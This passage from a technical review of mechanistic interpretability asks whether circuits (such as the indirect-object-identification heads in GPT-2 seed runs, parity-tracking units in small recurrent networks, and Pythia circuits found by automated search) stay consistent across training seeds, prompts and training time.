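| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |

At a threshold of 0.9, every seed needs two heads, and in each run exactly one of the 10,296 pairs is sufficient. The heads also sit at similar depths. Each pair has one head in layer 8, and the other is in layer 10 in four runs and in layer 9 in the fifth. (The numbers within a layer are arbitrary.)

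If the two heads could be anywhere in the network, the chance that all five runs would have one in the same layer is about one in 800. A head that acts at the end of the prompt probably has to be in the second half of the network, and if only layers 6 to 11 are available, the chance rises to about one in 60. Either way, the shared depth is unlikely to be a coincidence. Bali and colleagues found that attention patterns match least well across seeds in this part of a 12-layer network, but heads with similar causal roles could still have quite different attention patterns on ordinary text.

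He and colleagues don't report what the two heads do in each run. In OpenAI's model, the three heads are among the S-inhibition heads of the published circuit. The seed models may combine an S-inhibition head in layer 8 with a name-mover head in layer 9 or 10, but this guess is based only on depth, and heads in the same layer can have different functions. One could test whether deleting the layer 8 head makes later heads attend to the wrong name in all five runs.

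Unlike OpenAI's model, the five Stanford models rescale the attention scores in each layer. They also trained on different text, so the difference between them and OpenAI's model is not a seed effect. No pair of heads in OpenAI's model scores above 0.466. By this measure, changes in training data and design made more difference than any of the four changes of seed.

The circuits are also incomplete. Two heads are enough to switch the answer, but many others help produce it. The interventions apply only at the last token, while the heads that detect the repeated name act earlier in the prompt, so the five runs could still differ in how they detect the repetition.

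### Why the size jumps

At a threshold of 0.95, three of the five runs need two heads and the other two need three. He and colleagues cite this as evidence that models that differ only in seed can have different circuits. But the success rates of the best pairs of heads differ by at most seven percentage points, from 0.905 to 0.975. The difference in the number of heads depends on the threshold, since all five runs need two heads at 0.8 and three at 0.98.

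They call such a jump a cliff. Circuit size can change when a success rate moves slightly past the threshold, even though the network barely changes. Counting neurons above a correlation threshold has a related problem, but each neuron adds only a little to the total, whereas a single pair of heads can change the circuit size from two to three.

The two runs that fall short at the 0.95 threshold are also close to the 0.9 threshold. On 2,048 prompt pairs, a rate of 0.905 has a standard error of about 0.006, so another sample of prompts could put it below 0.9. The same is true of the three-head circuit in OpenAI's model. He et al. computed how many interventions it would take to establish, with at most a 5% chance of error, that two heads suffice at 0.9. The median was 391 for seed 81, whose best pair scores 0.975, and 72,728 for seed 343. They show that the number of interventions needed grows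 as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance quadruples the number.

Common practice, which is much less careful, is to estimate success rates from a sample of prompts and read the circuit size off the estimates. When the team did this with 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time. A published difference of one head between two models might therefore be due to the choice of prompts. Reporting the best success rate for each number of heads, as in the table, avoids most of this problem.

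Training time can also move a model across the threshold. He and colleagues repeated the test on saved versions of the run with seed 21. Between 200,000 and 400,000 training steps, its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%, while the best pair's success rate was successively 0.958, 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and 0.963. The circuit size at the 0.95 threshold therefore went from 2 heads to 3 and back to 2. Circuit size varied by as many heads within this run as it did across the five runs, although success rates varied more between seeds.

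### Thirty networks that compute parity

A second experiment used more seeds but much smaller networks. He et al. trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The 30 networks read six binary digits and tracked parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All of them reached 100% accuracy.

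The interchange intervention works much as before. Suppose the network reads 100 and a second copy of it reads 110. The team transfers the values of some hidden units from the second network to the first, which then reads 010. If those units carry the parity, the first network should output "odd", because 110 and 010 together contain three ones. Without the transfer, it would output "even", because 100 and 010 together contain two. There are only 512 combinations of the three inputs and 64 subsets of units, so the success rates are exact.

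At a threshold of 0.9, ten of the networks need two units, nineteen need three and one needs four. So networks trained in the same way on the same task can spread the same information over different numbers of units. This evidence is cleaner than the evidence from the language models, because it comes from six times as many seeds and has no sampling error from the prompts.

A threshold of 0.9 is easier to reach in the parity task than in the language task. The two parity sequences have the same parity half the time, so replacing nothing already succeeds on about half the combinations. In the language task, the two prompts always have different answers, so replacing nothing almost never succeeds.

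Circuit size also changes abruptly in this experiment. The team gradually moved one network's weights from one checkpoint to the next. At one point, the circuit size dropped from four units to three because a set of three units passed the 0.9 threshold. Accuracy was 100% before and after the drop.

### How much comes from the search for circuits?

He et al. could test every pair of heads because there are only about 10,000. A circuit made of connections between components can't be found by testing every possibility, because there are far too many subsets of connections. Researchers instead use automated methods to search for a small set of connections that preserves the model's performance. If such a method finds different circuits in models trained from two seeds, the difference could come from the networks, the prompts or the search.

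*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures how much circuits differ when the network stays the same. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, the kind of behaviour that induction heads support. The prompts varied only in how common their tokens were in the training data. The search method tests connections one by one and removes those that have little effect. Running it three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of prompts gave 75 circuits.

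The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But connections found only with one kind of token also helped on other kinds. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of the same frequency returned different circuits that did the same thing, probably because networks contain several routes for the same information, the search has to drop some of them, and small differences in the prompts affect which ones it keeps.

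To check that its search can detect different circuits, the study also includes small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these, deleting components showed that the two rules relied on different parts, and the search detected the difference.

When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, not only the connections that the search selected. In the Pythia models, this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. Two seeds might therefore appear to have equally good circuits even if the selected connections explain much less in one of them.

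Changing the form of the prompts can have larger effects. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built several versions of each of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both circuits worked on each other's versions in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

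They take this as evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. Their criterion for failure allows for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the search, so some of the failures in one direction might disappear if they repeated the search. The overlap between two circuits (the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either) was a poor guide to whether they worked on each other's prompts. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

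In GPT-2 small, circuits for indirect-object identification did not transfer in both directions between the two versions of the task in any of the seven pairs. This limits what the five Stanford runs can show, because He and colleagues averaged over 12 templates with the same basic structure. Two seeds could agree on those templates but handle three-person sentences differently.

Both studies suggest that a comparison between seeds needs a control like the reseeding ceiling for SAEs. Researchers would search for the circuit several times in each run, using fresh prompts, and check whether circuits from different runs differ more than circuits from the same run. A connection in one run has no labelled counterpart in another, so the comparison would have to use something like the types and depths of the heads.

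### Heads that change jobs during training

Heads can also change what they do within one run. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at checkpoints throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens. It abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through training, and other heads took over. The main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a series such as days of the week, also weakened towards the end of training as another head strengthened.

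The model kept solving the task throughout training. To test whether it also kept using the same procedure, the team measured how much of its performance depended on each of the three steps. For each step, they disrupted the heads expected to carry it out and divided the effect by that of disrupting every head that could have contributed. They did this at every checkpoint of the 160M model after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting shares stayed stable over training even when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

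A share of 50% means half of the measured effect came from heads outside the expected type, so another mechanism could have grown or shrunk among those heads without a visible change in the main procedure. The 160M model didn't use duplicate-token heads, but larger ones did. The number of components in a circuit also fluctuated, sometimes considerably, with no clear pattern by model or task.

These results make it less surprising that models trained from two seeds use different heads for the same job, because the heads doing a job can change within a single run without the model losing the ability. They don't show that the two models use the same procedure, since the team used one run at each size. The ten PolyPythia runs at 160 million parameters have the same architecture and checkpoints, so one could apply the same three measurements to each and compare the spread between seeds with the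 drift within a run.
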